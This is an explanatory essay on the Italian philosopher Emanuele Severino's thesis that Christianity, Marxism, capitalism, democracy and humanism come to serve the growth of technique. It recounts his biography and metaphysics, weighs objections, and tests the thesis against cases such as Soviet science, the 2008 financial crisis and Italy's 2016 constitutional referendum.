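# Emanuele Severino on why Christianity, Marxism, democracy and ethics fail to limit technique

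## What did Severino mean by technique, and what once limited it?

Emanuele Severino (1929–2020) was an Italian philosopher. In metaphysics, he argued that nothing that exists ever comes into being or passes away. He also argued that Christianity, Marxism, capitalism, democracy and humanism all try to use science and machinery for their own purposes, but end up serving the growth of the power they meant to use. He thought appeals to ethics or religion could not stop this, because the kind of truth that once gave such appeals their authority had collapsed.

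Severino came from Brescia and graduated at Pavia in 1950 with a thesis on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, supervised by the Catholic philosopher Gustavo Bontadini. He began teaching at the Catholic University of Milan in 1954 and became full professor of moral philosophy in 1962, as Brino (2024) recounts in *Emanuele Severino*. His conflict with the Church grew after he published *Ritornare a Parmenide* ("Returning to Parmenides", 1964), an article siding with the ancient Greek thinker Parmenides, who denied that being can come from nothing. *A proposito dell'Eterno, del divenire e della fede* (Teston, 2018) follows the dispute through the letters. In 1968 the Vatican's congregation for Catholic education objected that Severino treated the proofs of God's existence as a pseudo-problem, creation from nothing as absurd, and harmony between faith and reason as impossible. Severino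 asked for the doctrinal congregation, the former Holy Office, to take over the case so that nobody would confuse a philosophical disagreement with the student revolt then under way at the university. One of its three examiners, Cornelio Fabro, wrote that perhaps no atheism or heresy had ever criticised the foundations of Christianity so radically. The congregation sent its conclusions in February 1970, and Severino moved to Ca' Foscari University in Venice, where he taught for decades. He also wrote for the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* on subjects ranging from terrorism to bioethics, according to *Il ricordo del filosofo. Severino, il nuovo Parmenide che scommetteva sull'eterno* (Tomatis, 2020).

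Severino repeats the prediction about technique in many of his books. *Gli abitatori del tempo* ("The Inhabitants of Time"), subtitled "Christianity, Marxism, Technique", appeared in 1978, six years after the essays of *Essenza del nichilismo* had laid out the metaphysics, and was enlarged in 1981. A later edition is subtitled *La struttura dell'Occidente e il nichilismo*. According to its publisher's description, the inhabitants of time are the cultures, institutions and peoples who live by the belief that things are temporal and therefore nothing. *Democrazia, tecnica, capitalismo* (2009), published during the financial crisis, applied the same thinking to democracy and the market. Severino summarized the whole position in a lecture at the Italian Embassy in Moscow in December 1998, available in English as *Technics, Nihilism, Truth* (2011).

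### A tool with an aim

The Italian word is *tecnica*, which English translators render as "technics", "technology" or "technique". Severino uses it to mean the capacity, guided by modern science, to achieve ends of any kind. Technique acts through the scientific-technological apparatus, an organised whole that includes the sciences, the machines, the institutions that run them and the skills of the people who work there. In *La potenza dell'errare* (2013), Severino argues that such an apparatus has to become planetary because its goal is a power greater than any other, and that it will eventually stand above every state as a "Superstate" quite unlike the League of Nations or the United Nations.

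For Severino, technique already has an end, the unlimited growth of its own power. Most people instead think of it as a tool that gets its purpose from its users and is good or bad depending on who they are. In the Moscow lecture, Severino attributes this view to all the main movements of the West and rejects it.

In 2013 Severino wrote that technique *consists* in pursuing the indefinite increase of power, much as one might say that medicine consists in pursuing health, so he is not claiming that machines have wishes. This aim is unusual because it doesn't exclude other aims in the way they exclude each other. A capitalist world excludes a Christian one, so whoever works for the first works against the second, but a growing capacity to achieve ends is compatible with either. Severino also sees nothing inhuman in this aim, because Western thought has always pictured the human being as a force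 that coordinates means to achieve ends, and technique is the strongest form of that ability.

A defender of the ordinary view could accept nearly all of this and reply that more capacity is useful for almost any purpose, and that people still choose the purposes. So besides defining technique, Severino needs to show that its users come to put the growth of the instrument ahead of the goals it served, and that nothing has the authority to forbid this.

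Heidegger had already rejected the idea that technology is merely an instrument and had looked for its roots in Greek thought about being. Bortoluzzi (2021), in *Ontologie und Technik*, quotes Heidegger writing in 1966 that the question of being, properly understood, is the question of the essence of modern technology. Severino's *Il destino della tecnica* (1998) similarly asserts an unbroken continuity between Parmenides and science-guided technique. Bortoluzzi finds their diagnoses close but their theories of being extremely far apart. Heidegger held that being is different from the things that are, and that Western philosophy had forgotten the difference. Severino, as Brino explains, rejected this separation, holding that things too have being and that being is eternal.

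The disagreement affects what anyone could do about technique. Heidegger pointed towards letting things be, in their freedom. Pitari (2022) reports in *Martin Heidegger and Emanuele Severino* that Severino considered this path still trapped inside technology. One reason, according to the Moscow lecture, is that Heidegger still believed that things turn into other things, and Severino thought this belief underlies every will to make and unmake them.

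### What the Greeks put above change

According to Severino, the Greeks were the first to describe change in terms of being and nothingness. In these terms, when a log burns, the form of the wood goes into nothing and the form of the ash comes out of nothing. Severino calls this becoming, and he holds that Western thinkers soon treated it as the one fact beyond dispute.

It is also frightening, because if things arrive from nothing, no one can know what will arrive, and everything a person loves will return to nothing. The Greeks responded with the episteme, indisputable knowledge to which all events must conform. Severino derives the word from *epi*, "upon", and a verb meaning "to stand", and reads it as knowledge that stands over whatever happens. It holds for what exists, what no longer exists and what does not exist yet. Philosophers and theologians placed the immutables within the episteme.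 These were eternal things or laws, such as God or natural law, meant to make change intelligible and the suffering it brings bearable. Severino counts the political and economic institutions of the Western tradition, and science from Galileo to the nineteenth century, as products of the same outlook.

This gave prohibitions a basis beyond people's disapproval. If natural law forbids altering human embryos, a doctor who alters one acts against the way things necessarily are. No benefit can justify an exception, because the same law determines what counts as a benefit.

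Severino argues from the distinction between means and ends. People can modify a means or replace it with one that serves the end better. Truth cannot be a means in this sense, because if it served some purpose outside itself, something other than truth would control it and could replace it, and it would no longer be truth. So as long as people tried to conform their actions to truth, the growth of technique could not be their highest end. Believers in natural law often broke it, but this does not refute Severino's claim, which concerns the purpose that ranked highest.

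### How belief in change undid them

According to Severino, the immutables fell because they contradicted the belief on which their authors had built them. He credits the philosophy of the last century and a half with discovering this contradiction, but adds that most philosophers who reject absolute truth don't realize how strong their case is. His best-known name for the fall of the immutables is Nietzsche's "death of God". Another forerunner is the poet Giacomo Leopardi (1798–1837). *Emanuele Severino and the lógos of téchne* (2024) presents him as the only thinker who, in Severino's view, drew the full conclusion that if we can transform the world, everything is meaningless.

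The argument begins with a premise both sides accept, that things come out of nothing. If an indisputable law governs everything that happens, it must also govern tomorrow's events, or they might refute it. But tomorrow's events are, by assumption, still nothing, and a law that already binds them has settled in advance what they can be. The nothing they were supposed to come from is therefore not really nothing. No event is then really new, and becoming is only an appearance. Yet philosophers had introduced the law to explain becoming, which they took as evident. Anyone who still takes becoming as evident must therefore reject the law, along with every eternal thing and every political or moral programme that requires people to conform to a final truth.

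The argument's weak point seems to be the word "filled". The rules of chess apply to every future game without containing any of them, and a law can likewise constrain the future without specifying it. Severino would presumably answer that even one feature fixed beforehand does not come from nothing, and that becoming in the Greek sense allows no exceptions. That answer is consistent, but it makes novelty a very demanding notion. Someone who merely thinks that there was no ash in the grate this morning is not committed to that notion. The argument applies to those who combine eternal laws with an emergence from nothing so complete that no condition precedes it. The lecture asserts, more than it demonstrates, the large historical thesis that the whole Western tradition did so.

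The claim that "no eternal law can bind what has yet to happen" is itself about everything that has yet to happen, so if becoming refutes all such claims, it refutes this one too. The argument therefore gives better grounds for doubting the immutables than for declaring them impossible. Bortoluzzi acknowledges a related tension in the whole project of seeking the truth of an age that admits no truths.

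The thesis needs less logic as a description of what happened to their authority. In the opening chapter of *Capitalismo senza futuro* (2012), Severino cites the two world wars and the Arab Spring as signs of peoples turning away from the Western tradition. In the wars, democracies destroyed the absolutism of the Central and Ottoman empires and then that of Nazism and fascism. These events had many other causes, but few legislators in Europe now defend a statute by deducing it from the eternal order of things. Severino does not claim that the process is over, and in Moscow he compared the old truth to a large dead leaf still hanging from the branch.

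### Does only power remain?

Severino concludes from this collapse that once a movement can no longer claim indisputable truth, its worth coincides with its power, meaning its practical ability to prevail over other movements and impose its aim on them. The rule about embryos now expresses what its supporters want, and it lasts as long as they can enforce it. He sees no reason, within the belief in becoming, why people should refrain from doing what they are able to do. The 2013 book adds that philosophy, by showing that no absolute limit on human action is possible, entitles those who run the apparatus to treat every such limit as illegitimate.

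Severino moves too quickly from "no indisputable truth" to "only power". People mostly go by reasons that they find good but might one day give up, which are neither unrevisable truths nor brute preferences. Severino himself notes in the lecture that modern science no longer presents itself as absolute truth and now offers hypothetical-deductive knowledge, meaning consequences drawn from assumptions that remain open to revision. Yet people still judge theories of combustion by the evidence, which would favor the better theory however little power its defenders had.

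Severino could reply that science proves his point, since a theory prevails by letting people predict and control things, and control is power. But the power to make wood burn as predicted is different from the power to force an aim on a rival, and only the second would make a limit "one force among others". Moral reasons are harder to test than theories of combustion, and disagreement about them lasts longer. Even so, a surgeon who would not operate without the patient's consent may admit that this principle is fallible and still refuse when the operation would be profitable and no one would find out. The principle then has some influence on the surgeon's decision that neither certainty nor force explains.

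A weaker but still uncomfortable claim survives. When a limit rests on fallible reasons, those who gain from relaxing it can keep reopening the question, which the immutables were at least supposed to settle for good. If the pressure to relax is constant, revisable limits may give way one after another, even though each had decent reasons behind it. Whether they do depends on how strong the pressure is and where it comes from. Those are questions about rivalry between human groups, and they cannot be answered from the logic of becoming.

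### The eternity of everything

Severino himself did not believe in becoming. If wood becomes ash, he argues, then at the end of the process the wood *is* ash, and so is something other than itself. If the wood has gone into nothing, then there is a time at which something that is not nothing is nothing. Both are contradictions, so neither happens. He concludes that every being, including each instant of the burning log, is eternal, and that what we call change is eternal things entering and leaving the field of what appears, as the sun goes on shining after it has set. He denied that anything in experience is created or annihilated, but he did not deny the variety of experience, and Tomatis rightly warns against joking that he did. Nihilism usually means the breakdown of traditional values, but Severino uses the word for the belief that things are at some time nothing. He finds this belief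 in Plato and the Church as much as in science, and he considers technique its most coherent expression. An obvious reply, which many readers will find sufficient, is that "the wood no longer exists" means only that there is no wood now, and does not assign to the wood the property of being nothing.

Readers can assess Severino's diagnosis of technique without accepting that everything is eternal, as he makes clear in the preface to *Capitalismo senza futuro*. He asks the reader to imagine a circle inside an infinitely larger one. The inner circle is the belief in becoming, which everyone shares and which he calls extreme folly. The outer circle is the truth that everything is eternal. His forecast that technique will dominate belongs to the inner circle, because it describes where people will arrive if they go on believing what they already believe. Readers can therefore judge his account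 of technique's aim, his argument against the immutables and his prediction about the movements that use technique without accepting his metaphysics. Other parts do depend on it, including his claims that technique is an error, that the will never obtains what it wants, and that the folly must one day fade.

In the same preface, Severino writes that his forecast shows what peoples are bound to want and is not advice. The decline of a tradition, which he calls *tramonto* ("sunset"), does not have to mean its disappearance. Private profit may well survive the decline of capitalism, but the will to make profit the purpose of a society disappears.

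## Why would those who use technique end up serving it?

Severino thought the pressure came from rivalry. In the Moscow lecture he recalled that the conflicts among capitalism, democracy and Christianity had stayed in the background while the Soviet Union was their common enemy. After it collapsed, capitalists resisted limits set in the name of Christian solidarity or democracy. Democrats opposed both unruly markets and churches that wanted their dogmas turned into law. The Catholic Church objected to an economy run for profit instead of the common good, and to freedom cut off from truth.

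Severino's name for such movements is the forces of the tradition, or traditional forces. Each wants to prevail and needs technique to do it. Even charity, he remarks, now tries to reach the poor of the whole planet and cannot do so without technique. From here Severino gets to the reversal of means and end in a single paragraph, which contains six steps:

1. The traditional forces have conflicting aims, and each tries to prevail over the others.
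2. Each needs the scientific-technological apparatus in order to prevail.
3. A force whose values hamper its part of the apparatus falls behind rivals whose values hamper theirs less.
4. So a force that wants to prevail has to stop its own values from weakening the apparatus.
5. When its values and the growth of the apparatus pull in different directions, it therefore chooses growth, which has become its first aim.
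6. The old aim survives to the extent that it helps the apparatus grow. It has become a means.

The first three steps are assumptions about the world, and Severino draws the other three from them. He expected that people would eventually make profits and promote democracy to increase the power of technique, for as long as that worked, instead of using technique to make profits or preserve democracy. In the 2009 book, he describes a chain in which democracy becomes a means of capitalism, and capitalism a means of technique.

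Severino insists in the preface to *Capitalismo senza futuro* that a part of human life is not the same thing when it is a means as when it is the end of what people do. The difference may barely show outwardly. One university might teach philosophy because truth matters, and another because employers like graduates who can argue. They can offer the same course, but the second would lose its reason to do so if employers stopped wanting such graduates.

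### An aim that any rival can accept

Severino thinks that rivals who put their own goals second all put technique's aim first. They do so because that aim, the unlimited growth of technique's power, does not compete with their goals as those goals compete with one another. A Christian and an investor can both want better hospitals and cheaper energy, so they can both come to favor growth without either converting the other. The apparatus also aims to reproduce itself, according to a 1988 passage quoted in Magris's *La questione della tecnica* (2014), which compares Severino with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk.

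This aim excludes more than Severino's wording suggests. Some people want a valley never to be dammed, or human embryos never to be altered, and these ends mean leaving a capacity unused. Severino would agree that technique cannot accommodate them, since he holds that the apparatus is bound only by its will to dissolve every bond. Building capacity also uses limited resources that other ends need. A hospital that spent its whole budget on training surgeons and buying scanners would treat nobody. Technique's aim is therefore compatible with most particular ends if they come second, but not with an end that sets a permanent limit.

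### Two rivals

The following example is not Severino's. Two rival states each start with 100 units of power, meaning the ability to prevail. One grows by 10% a year. The other bans certain kinds of research and work on moral grounds, and grows by 5% a year. After ten years they have about 259 and 163 units, and after fifteen the first is twice as strong as the second. The second state can keep its ban and lose, or lift the ban. Magris explains that, in Severino's terms, a force in this position perishes either way, by defeat or by giving up what made it distinct.

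The result depends on four assumptions: the two states are rivals, limits reduce a state's power, no level of power is enough, and they cannot make an agreement that both will keep.

Without rivalry, the slower state is 63% stronger than it was and has no reason to care that the other has reached 259. Severino has other arguments that might explain why growth would continue even then. One is that a means wears out in use, so those who depend on it have to keep restoring it. Another, from the Moscow lecture, is that people who turn to a saviour, whether God or technique, at first treat it as a means to their own salvation. Then they realize that a saviour they control is as weak as they are, and they make its power their goal.

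Wear and tear is a reason for maintenance, but maintenance doesn't require endless growth. The thought about the saviour comes closer to what Severino needs, because people who fear death may never feel that medicine is strong enough. It is still a conjecture about how frightened people behave, and many sick people only want to get well. But Severino needs some explanation of this kind, because he expects all humankind eventually to take on the task of increasing technique's power. Once everyone shares that goal, rivalry between the old forces can't explain why they keep pursuing it.

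Competition puts pressure only on limits that slow growth. If the ban doesn't slow growth, both states reach 259. Some limits even raise growth. If safety rules prevented enough accidents to raise it to 11%, the careful state would reach 284 and the careless one would be under pressure to copy it. Severino could say that a rule people keep because it raises growth is already a means. But competition doesn't force anyone to treat the rule as a means, since a state whose citizens keep it out of conscience grows just as fast.

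If a power of 150 is enough to deter any attacker, however strong, the slower state reaches it during the ninth year and can keep its ban. Severino himself thought that nuclear arsenals had produced a balance in which neither superpower could prevail. He also wrote in 1988 that no level of power is final, but he was describing the aim of the apparatus. Engineers can always build something stronger, but that doesn't show that a rival needs it. Bettineschi (2022), in *Tecnica, capitalismo, giustizia. Dieci lezioni su Severino*, makes the point about the rivals instead, saying that they seek ever more power because they need it to survive. That is true where a new advance can make old defences worthless, for instance if one state learned to destroy the other's missiles before launch, but it is less true where defence is cheap.

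Finally, if both states hold their growth to 5%, each has 163 after ten years and neither has fallen behind.

### Must people live for what they cannot do without?

People have to eat before they can do much else, but they don't live for food. A state may likewise put its power first, because everything else depends on it, and still want that power for the sake of its citizens' freedom. If so, Severino has shown that technique is indispensable, but not that it is anyone's final end.

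The best answer open to Severino is that people's real aim is whatever they never sacrifice. Hardly anyone treats food that way, since people fast, skip lunch to finish a job, and stop eating when they are full. But if a government gives up one freedom after another whenever keeping it would mean less power, and never gives up power to protect a freedom, we can learn little about its real aim from its speeches about freedom.

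This is a good test of sincerity, but it doesn't settle what someone ultimately wants. A diver never gives up the air supply under water but takes off the tank after surfacing, which shows that the air was a means of diving and not the reason for it. Similarly, if a state would keep building up power after the threat from its rivals disappeared, the reversal of means and end is complete. If it would stop, power is still a means, though one that governs everything the state does while the danger lasts.

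Severino could say that the danger never ends, so the two kinds of state never behave differently. That may be right under constant threat. But they would behave differently if they were offered a reliable truce, because only a state that wants power for the sake of something else has a reason to accept it.

Severino also argues that an action given a different aim becomes a different action. According to Magris, he applies this to capitalism, which destroys the earth it depends on. To survive, capitalism has to protect the earth as well as make profits, and by taking on that additional aim it stops being capitalism. This reasoning makes the decline of the traditional forces too easy to prove. A carpenter who starts finishing work early to look after his children has changed his aim, but he is still a carpenter and may still care about making good tables. By Severino's standard, any aim that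 people had to balance against another would have declined long before modern science.

### Could the rivals agree to hold back?

Severino's strongest reply to the idea of an agreement is that it lasts only if someone can enforce it. Today that requires satellites to spot violations and weapons or sanctions to punish them. An enforcer would have to be stronger than every party and stay ahead as the parties advanced, which brings back the growth that the agreement was supposed to stop. His planetary "Superstate" would be such an enforcer. He makes a similar point in Moscow about the rich and the poor, who he thinks can settle their conflict only if both resort to technique.

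He is right that agreements need power behind them, but not all of them need power that grows without limit. Suppose one of the two states cheats for one year, growing at 10%, then gets caught and goes back to 5%. It ends the decade at about 171 against the other's 163, a lead of 5%. The other state can accept that lead or cancel it by growing at 10% for one year. The agreement works without a superior enforcer because inspectors notice the cheating within a year and the other state can respond. The inspectors will need better instruments as violations become harder to see, so some technique does grow, but in this case its growth helps enforce the limit.

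The figures are very different if cheating brings a large, sudden gain in power. A state that could secretly triple its power in a few months might win before any inspector reported the violation, and its rival, knowing this, would be foolish to rely on the agreement. Severino's reply is therefore strong when violations are easy to hide and quickly decisive, but much weaker when they are slow and visible.

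### Tendency or destiny?

In 1988 Severino called the growing dominance of scientific rationality over ideology the "fundamental tendency" of our time. Ten years later, in Moscow, he called the outcome inevitable and said that capitalism and democracy were destined to become subordinate to technique. This later claim needs a different kind of proof from the claim that a tendency exists.

The claim that competition tends to make rivals drop limits that put them at a disadvantage is empirical. To test it, researchers would have to collect many rivalries between groups that accepted different limits, and decide beforehand what counts as dropping a limit. They could then check whether groups drop limits more often when competition is fiercer and the disadvantage is greater. A few limits that lasted would weaken the claim but not refute it. Severino offers revealing examples but no such survey.

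The claim does not depend on Severino's account of becoming. The German philosopher Günther Anders, whom Tarquini compares with Severino in *La tecnica e il destino dell'uomo*, reached nearly the same conclusion by looking at machines, without tracing technique back to any philosophical doctrine. Anders wrote in 1956 that "the making of means has become the purpose of our existence."

Tarquini points out that the significance of the thesis depends on how broadly one understands technique. If technique covers every arrangement of means to ends, then everything people do is technical and the thesis is nearly trivial. If it refers to the actual system of machines and industries, the thesis is substantial, but it is unclear whether people have any room outside that system. Tarquini thinks they have some, because anyone who can question the system has already stepped back from it.

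To prove necessity, Severino would have to show that the conditions behind the slower state's dilemma can never permanently end. Rivals would always have to remain rivals, no level of power could be enough for them, no agreement between them could last, and the limits they cared about would always have to reduce their power. One permanent exception would refute his claim. He could reply that any exception will eventually end, but he sets no date, so no observation could count against that reply.

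This would not have troubled Severino, who writes in the 2012 preface that his forecast is more radical than anything science can offer, and is neither a scientific prediction nor a prophecy. It is supposed to follow from the belief in becoming. Magris finds the consequences of Severino's thought unavoidable but unacceptable as the final judgment on the present age.

They are easier to avoid than Magris suggests, because they would be unavoidable only if the belief in becoming made rivalry unavoidable. In a passage Magris quotes from *Capitalismo senza futuro*, Severino argues that it does, because people have always conceived of things in such a way that each is inevitably in conflict with the others and with itself. To become ash, the wood has to be at odds with what it is. But "conflict" here means only that the same thing cannot be both wood and ash. This doesn't imply that two villages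 that both want firewood must fight over the forest. They could believe in becoming and still divide it.

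## Does the argument hold for Marxism, Christianity, humanism and democracy?

When Severino spoke in Moscow in 1998, Soviet Marxism had already fallen, and he treated its fall as the model for the other traditional forces. The Soviet state had meant science and industry to serve a classless society, and it tied both to Marxist doctrine. Severino argued that this doctrine weakened the Soviet part of the apparatus far more than capitalism weakened the Western part. To survive, the state had to save its part of the apparatus, including a nuclear arsenal able to destroy the planet, so it gradually gave up Marxism.

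The history of Soviet science supports him. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics as bourgeois, and Soviet biologists lost much of a generation's work. A similar campaign threatened physics, and officials planned a 1949 conference to condemn "idealist" ideas in relativity and quantum mechanics. They cancelled it, by the usual account because the physicists building the atomic bomb had warned that they needed both theories. Soviet leaders set doctrine aside in physics to protect the bomb project, though they kept it in biology despite the damage to harvests.

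Severino's argument explains the collapse of 1991 less well. A state that gives up its doctrine to keep its power ought to succeed, but the Soviet Union broke up within seven years of Mikhail Gorbachev taking office. Economists often stress that planners had no market prices by which to judge what was scarce, and that factory managers gained little by innovating. This fits Severino's account, since the state kept markets out partly because of its doctrine. Other explanations have little to do with whether Marxism hampered technology. The oil price fell sharply in 1986, which left the Soviet Union with less foreign currency to buy grain abroad. National movements grew in the Baltic republics and then in Ukraine, and Gorbachev mostly declined to hold the union together by force.

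Severino also said in Moscow that the might of the technological tool had become the goal of Russia and the other former Soviet republics. Yet by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the nuclear weapons on their soil to Russia. They gave up less than it seems, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, but a state that put the growth of its power first would have tried harder to keep the weapons. Many Ukrainians have regretted the decision since Russia invaded, which supports Severino's view of what happens to states that disarm among rivals, but not his claim about what these republics wanted.

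China supports his argument better, at least in economics. Severino (2008), in *Efeito estufa e bem-estar*, the Portuguese translation of an article for *Corriere della Sera*, mentions "communist" China's "paradoxical" adoption of capitalism. From 1978 the party under Deng Xiaoping broke up the collective farms, invited foreign investors and made science and technology one of its "four modernizations". But the party kept its monopoly of power, and it has been willing to give up economic gains to protect it. In November 2020, days after the businessman Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, they blocked a share sale by his company Ant Group that would have been the largest in history. If people's real aim is whatever they never sacrifice, the party's real aim seems to be staying in power. It has treated both Marxist economics and technical growth as means to that end.

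### Christianity

Christians have tried to subject every use of power to God's law. Severino thought the Church had compromised this aim long before modern technique. In *Pensieri sul cristianesimo* (1995), which Alfio Fantinel reviewed, he begins with the rich young man whom Jesus tells to give everything to the poor. Taken literally, the advice would ruin the young man, but he would save his soul by renouncing his wealth. In Severino's reading, the Church turned this into advice to give as much as possible short of ruin, so that the world's poor can survive. A Church with that aim needs hospitals, transport and money, and has reason to want more of them. This helps explain Severino's brief remark in Moscow that worldwide charity cannot do without technique.

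Needing technique doesn't by itself make charity subordinate to it, however, because the pressure to put technique first comes from rivalry. If a government vaccinates the children in a village before the mission nurse arrives, the mission has got what it wanted. A church competing for converts or political influence is more exposed to that pressure. The argument is weakest against Christians who don't try to prevail over anyone. Amish communities in North America decide which machines to allow by considering how each would affect the family and the congregation. There are about 400,000 Amish, roughly twice as many as twenty years ago. But they live under the protection of a heavily armed state, and their limits on technology don't apply to anyone else.

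Severino's second argument concerns certainty. He held that Christianity took its ideas of unquestionable truth and an eternal God from the Greeks, and that even creation out of nothing would have been unthinkable without Greek thought about nothingness. The publisher's description of *Gli abitatori del tempo* makes the same point about time, which Severino said Greek thinkers conceived first, "once and for all", and which now dominates the earth as technique. He concluded that Christianity falls if the Greek episteme does.

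*Cristianesimo e Emanuele Severino* (Toniolo and Testoni, 2021) collects replies from theologians and philosophers. In the preface, the theologian Andrea Toniolo writes that Christianity has from the beginning taken form in cultures all over the world, including those most distant from it. Severino severely judged the Christianity that came through Greek thought, Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, but if Toniolo is right, the faith can outlive that philosophy.

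Severino had already rejected this way out. According to Fantinel, he thought Christianity became something "indefinable" and wretched outside metaphysical thought, because the claim that God became man is scandalous only if God is already eternal and unchangeable. But first-century Jews didn't need Greek metaphysics to be scandalized by the worship of a man, because their scriptures forbade it.

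Another of Severino's arguments undercuts this one. Aquinas defined faith as an assent of the intellect that the will brings about, with the help of grace, where evidence is lacking. Severino infers that doubt is the foundation of faith. Since Jesus demanded faith without hesitation, he concludes that nobody has it and that "Christ saves no one." If he is right that believers always doubted, their faith never rested on indisputable knowledge, and they lose less than he thinks when such knowledge becomes impossible. They do lose the claim to bind unbelievers by natural reason, which matters a good deal for a Church that wants its moral teaching to shape the law.

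Cardinal Angelo Scola, who debated Severino in Padua in 2009, gave a different Christian reply. He said that technoscience can lengthen life and hide death but cannot free people from the "background noise" of death. Severino agreed that technique could not save anyone from nothingness, but he predicted that people would serve technique anyway.

One reason was his argument that people who use a saviour for their own ends come to make its power their goal. Where the saviour is God, Christians can answer with Augustine's distinction between what people use for the sake of something else and what they enjoy for its own sake. Augustine held that only God deserves to be enjoyed in the full sense. On this view, anyone who treats God as a means to survival has misunderstood God, and corrects the mistake by coming to want what God wants. Believers who pray "thy will be done" are asking for what Severino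 describes as their subordination.

The comparison with technique then becomes doubtful. Believers surrender to God's will because they think God is good and loves them. Patients may depend completely on a scanner, but they don't think it is good or loves them. If they found they couldn't control it, they would have more reason to fear it than to adopt its growth as their purpose.

### Humanism

Humanists make human dignity the standard that technique must meet. Severino replies that the West already sees the human being as someone who arranges means and ends. "To the Western mind," he said in Moscow, "man is technics." On this view, anyone who judges technique by human nature is using technique's own standard, and can object only that there is too little technique.

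The Italian philosopher Umberto Galimberti reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. Severino thinks technique fulfils what the West took human beings to be, while Galimberti thinks it displaces them. Galimberti (2015), in *O Ser Humano na Era da Técnica*, describes people as employees of their equipment, who carry out prescribed tasks while their personality is set aside. He argues that the categories of humanism no longer explain the age, because technique has become the subject of history and human beings its obedient servants.

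The historical premise is too sweeping. Aristotle separated making, which aims at a product, from acting, where acting well is itself the end. Kant held that people must never treat a person merely as a means. Fantinel reports Severino's objection that Kant's moral conscience is only a faith, since it consists in the will to conform to a universal law. Even if that is correct, it shows that Kant failed to prove his picture of the human being, not that his picture is the same as technique's.

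The conclusion also does not follow from the premise. A being that arranges means to achieve ends can notice when a means is defeating its end. For example, a town may widen a road to bring in shoppers and then find that nobody wants to walk there.

In a 2016 newspaper article, which Onori (2016) quotes at length in *La democrazia svuotata del suo contenuto*, Severino himself wrote something harder to reconcile with the Moscow lecture. He says the coming domination of technique forms a new way of being human, different from the Christian, Renaissance, Enlightenment, capitalist and communist interpretations. If it differs from all of these, each of them contained something besides the arranging of means, and a humanist would judge technique by that.

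### Capitalism after the crash

Severino's *Democrazia, tecnica, capitalismo* appeared in July 2009, ten months after Lehman Brothers failed. The economist Stefano Zamagni had already described the crisis as systemic rather than a passing downturn in *La lezione e il monito di una crisi annunciata* (Zamagni, November 2008). According to the publisher's description of his book, Severino went further and traced the crisis to a process running through the whole history of the West, in which democracy is becoming a means of capitalism and capitalism a means of technique. He added in the 2012 preface to *Capitalismo senza futuro* that no economic, moral, religious or political remedy could resolve the crisis.

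Events in Washington fit the first half of this ordering. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. The Dow Jones index fell by more points than on any previous day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. Icelandic voters showed that this outcome wasn't inevitable when they refused, in 2010 and again in 2011, to guarantee repayment to Britain and the Netherlands for the losses of a failed Icelandic bank. In 2013 an international court found that Iceland had broken no law.

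The crisis offers much less evidence for the second half, since governments in 2008 rescued lenders rather than laboratories. In a newspaper interview about the Iraq war, excerpted by the Fondazione Bassetti, Severino argued that technique provides the survival that capitalism believes it must provide itself, so that the will to power starts to use capitalism. We can learn from this what people need most, but not whether technique or capitalism gives way when the two conflict. Magatti and Martinelli (2012), in *Dentro e oltre le illusioni del capitalismo tecno-nichilista*, describe technique as a strong ally of the market, and an alliance would explain the same facts.

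To decide between a ranking and an alliance, one would look for cases where profit and technical capacity conflict. Bettineschi devotes a lecture to one source of such cases, the contradiction between capitalism's need for scarcity and fair competition and its will to remove every limit. For example, a pharmaceutical company could often let others make its drug cheaply for everyone who needs it, but a state-enforced patent keeps the drug scarce. Defenders of patents answer that profits fund the next drug, in which case the present scarcity adds to technical capacity later. But when a patent covers a trivial change to an old drug, profit takes priority over technical capacity.

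Severino argues that capitalism must change its aim to save the earth, and so stop being capitalism. He makes this argument more cautiously in a 2008 article replying to the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg, who argued that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would cost a great deal and save few lives. Severino was willing to suppose that science might clear capitalism of the charge of ruining the planet. But he thought the mere belief that capitalism was ruining it would be enough to make capitalists change direction, because the belief was spreading among them. He thought Lomborg's own proposal would also change capitalism's aim, since Lomborg wanted production to aim at a better life and a better environment, whereas the final aim of capitalism is the indefinite growth of profit. So Lomborg, like the Catholic Church when it calls for an economy of the common good, was working for the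 destruction of capitalism without noticing.

A carbon tax shows a gap in this argument. The tax makes coal more expensive, but a company that switches to wind power to save money still aims at profit. The voters who wanted the tax had a different aim, but it wasn't new, since most of them presumably allowed companies to seek profit because they expected to benefit. Severino could insist that such a society was never capitalist, but then his prediction that capitalism will decline would mean little.

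Severino ends the article by inferring that technique is primary from the fact that human well-being now requires technological development. This treats a condition for achieving the goal as part of the goal. If people want technology because it makes them better off, they have a reason to refuse the technologies that don't.

### What voters can refuse

In December 2016 Italians voted on a constitutional reform by Matteo Renzi's government that would have greatly reduced the powers of the Senate. In the *Corriere della Sera* article that Onori quotes, Severino placed the vote within the passage from the primacy of politics to the primacy of technique. In Onori's summary, voting Yes meant going along with a tendency to change the Constitution more than approving the reform's contents. Severino called every attempt to put politics first again a rearguard fight. He also asked whether a constitution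 that claims, in the language of natural law, to protect human rights might really be protecting one historical interpretation of what a human being is. Onori also reports a harsher point, that technique will have to limit the demand for democracy to make the world less dangerous.

People on both sides of the referendum made similar diagnoses. Onori, a Catholic lawyer, concluded that voting No was a sign of resistance to nihilism. Luciano Violante, a former president of the Chamber of Deputies, also thought that finance and politics had changed places, but he concluded in *La riforma costituzionale e il referendum* (2016) that Italians should vote Yes so that politics could recover its ability to decide.

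The No side won with 59.11%, according to La Civiltà Cattolica's *Oltre il no al referendum*, which adds that the vote had turned into a judgment on Renzi, who resigned. Settis (2016), in *Una lezione attuale*, notes that voters had rejected another sweeping reform by a similar margin in 2006, although millions of young people had joined the electorate since. In both votes, a majority kept procedures that governments of different parties wanted to change, though this can't refute a forecast with no date.

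The following March, Severino (2017) repeated in *Il tramonto della politica* his forecast that the management of political processes must pass from politicians to science and technique. Italy has often seemed to be moving that way. Lamanna (2022), in *Le tentazioni tecnocratiche nel vuoto della politica*, applied Severino's idea to the moment when Italy narrowly avoided having unelected experts as both head of state and head of government. But an expert who needs a parliamentary majority still depends on politicians to stay in power. Mario Draghi, the former central banker who led the government, resigned that July after parties in his coalition withdrew their support.

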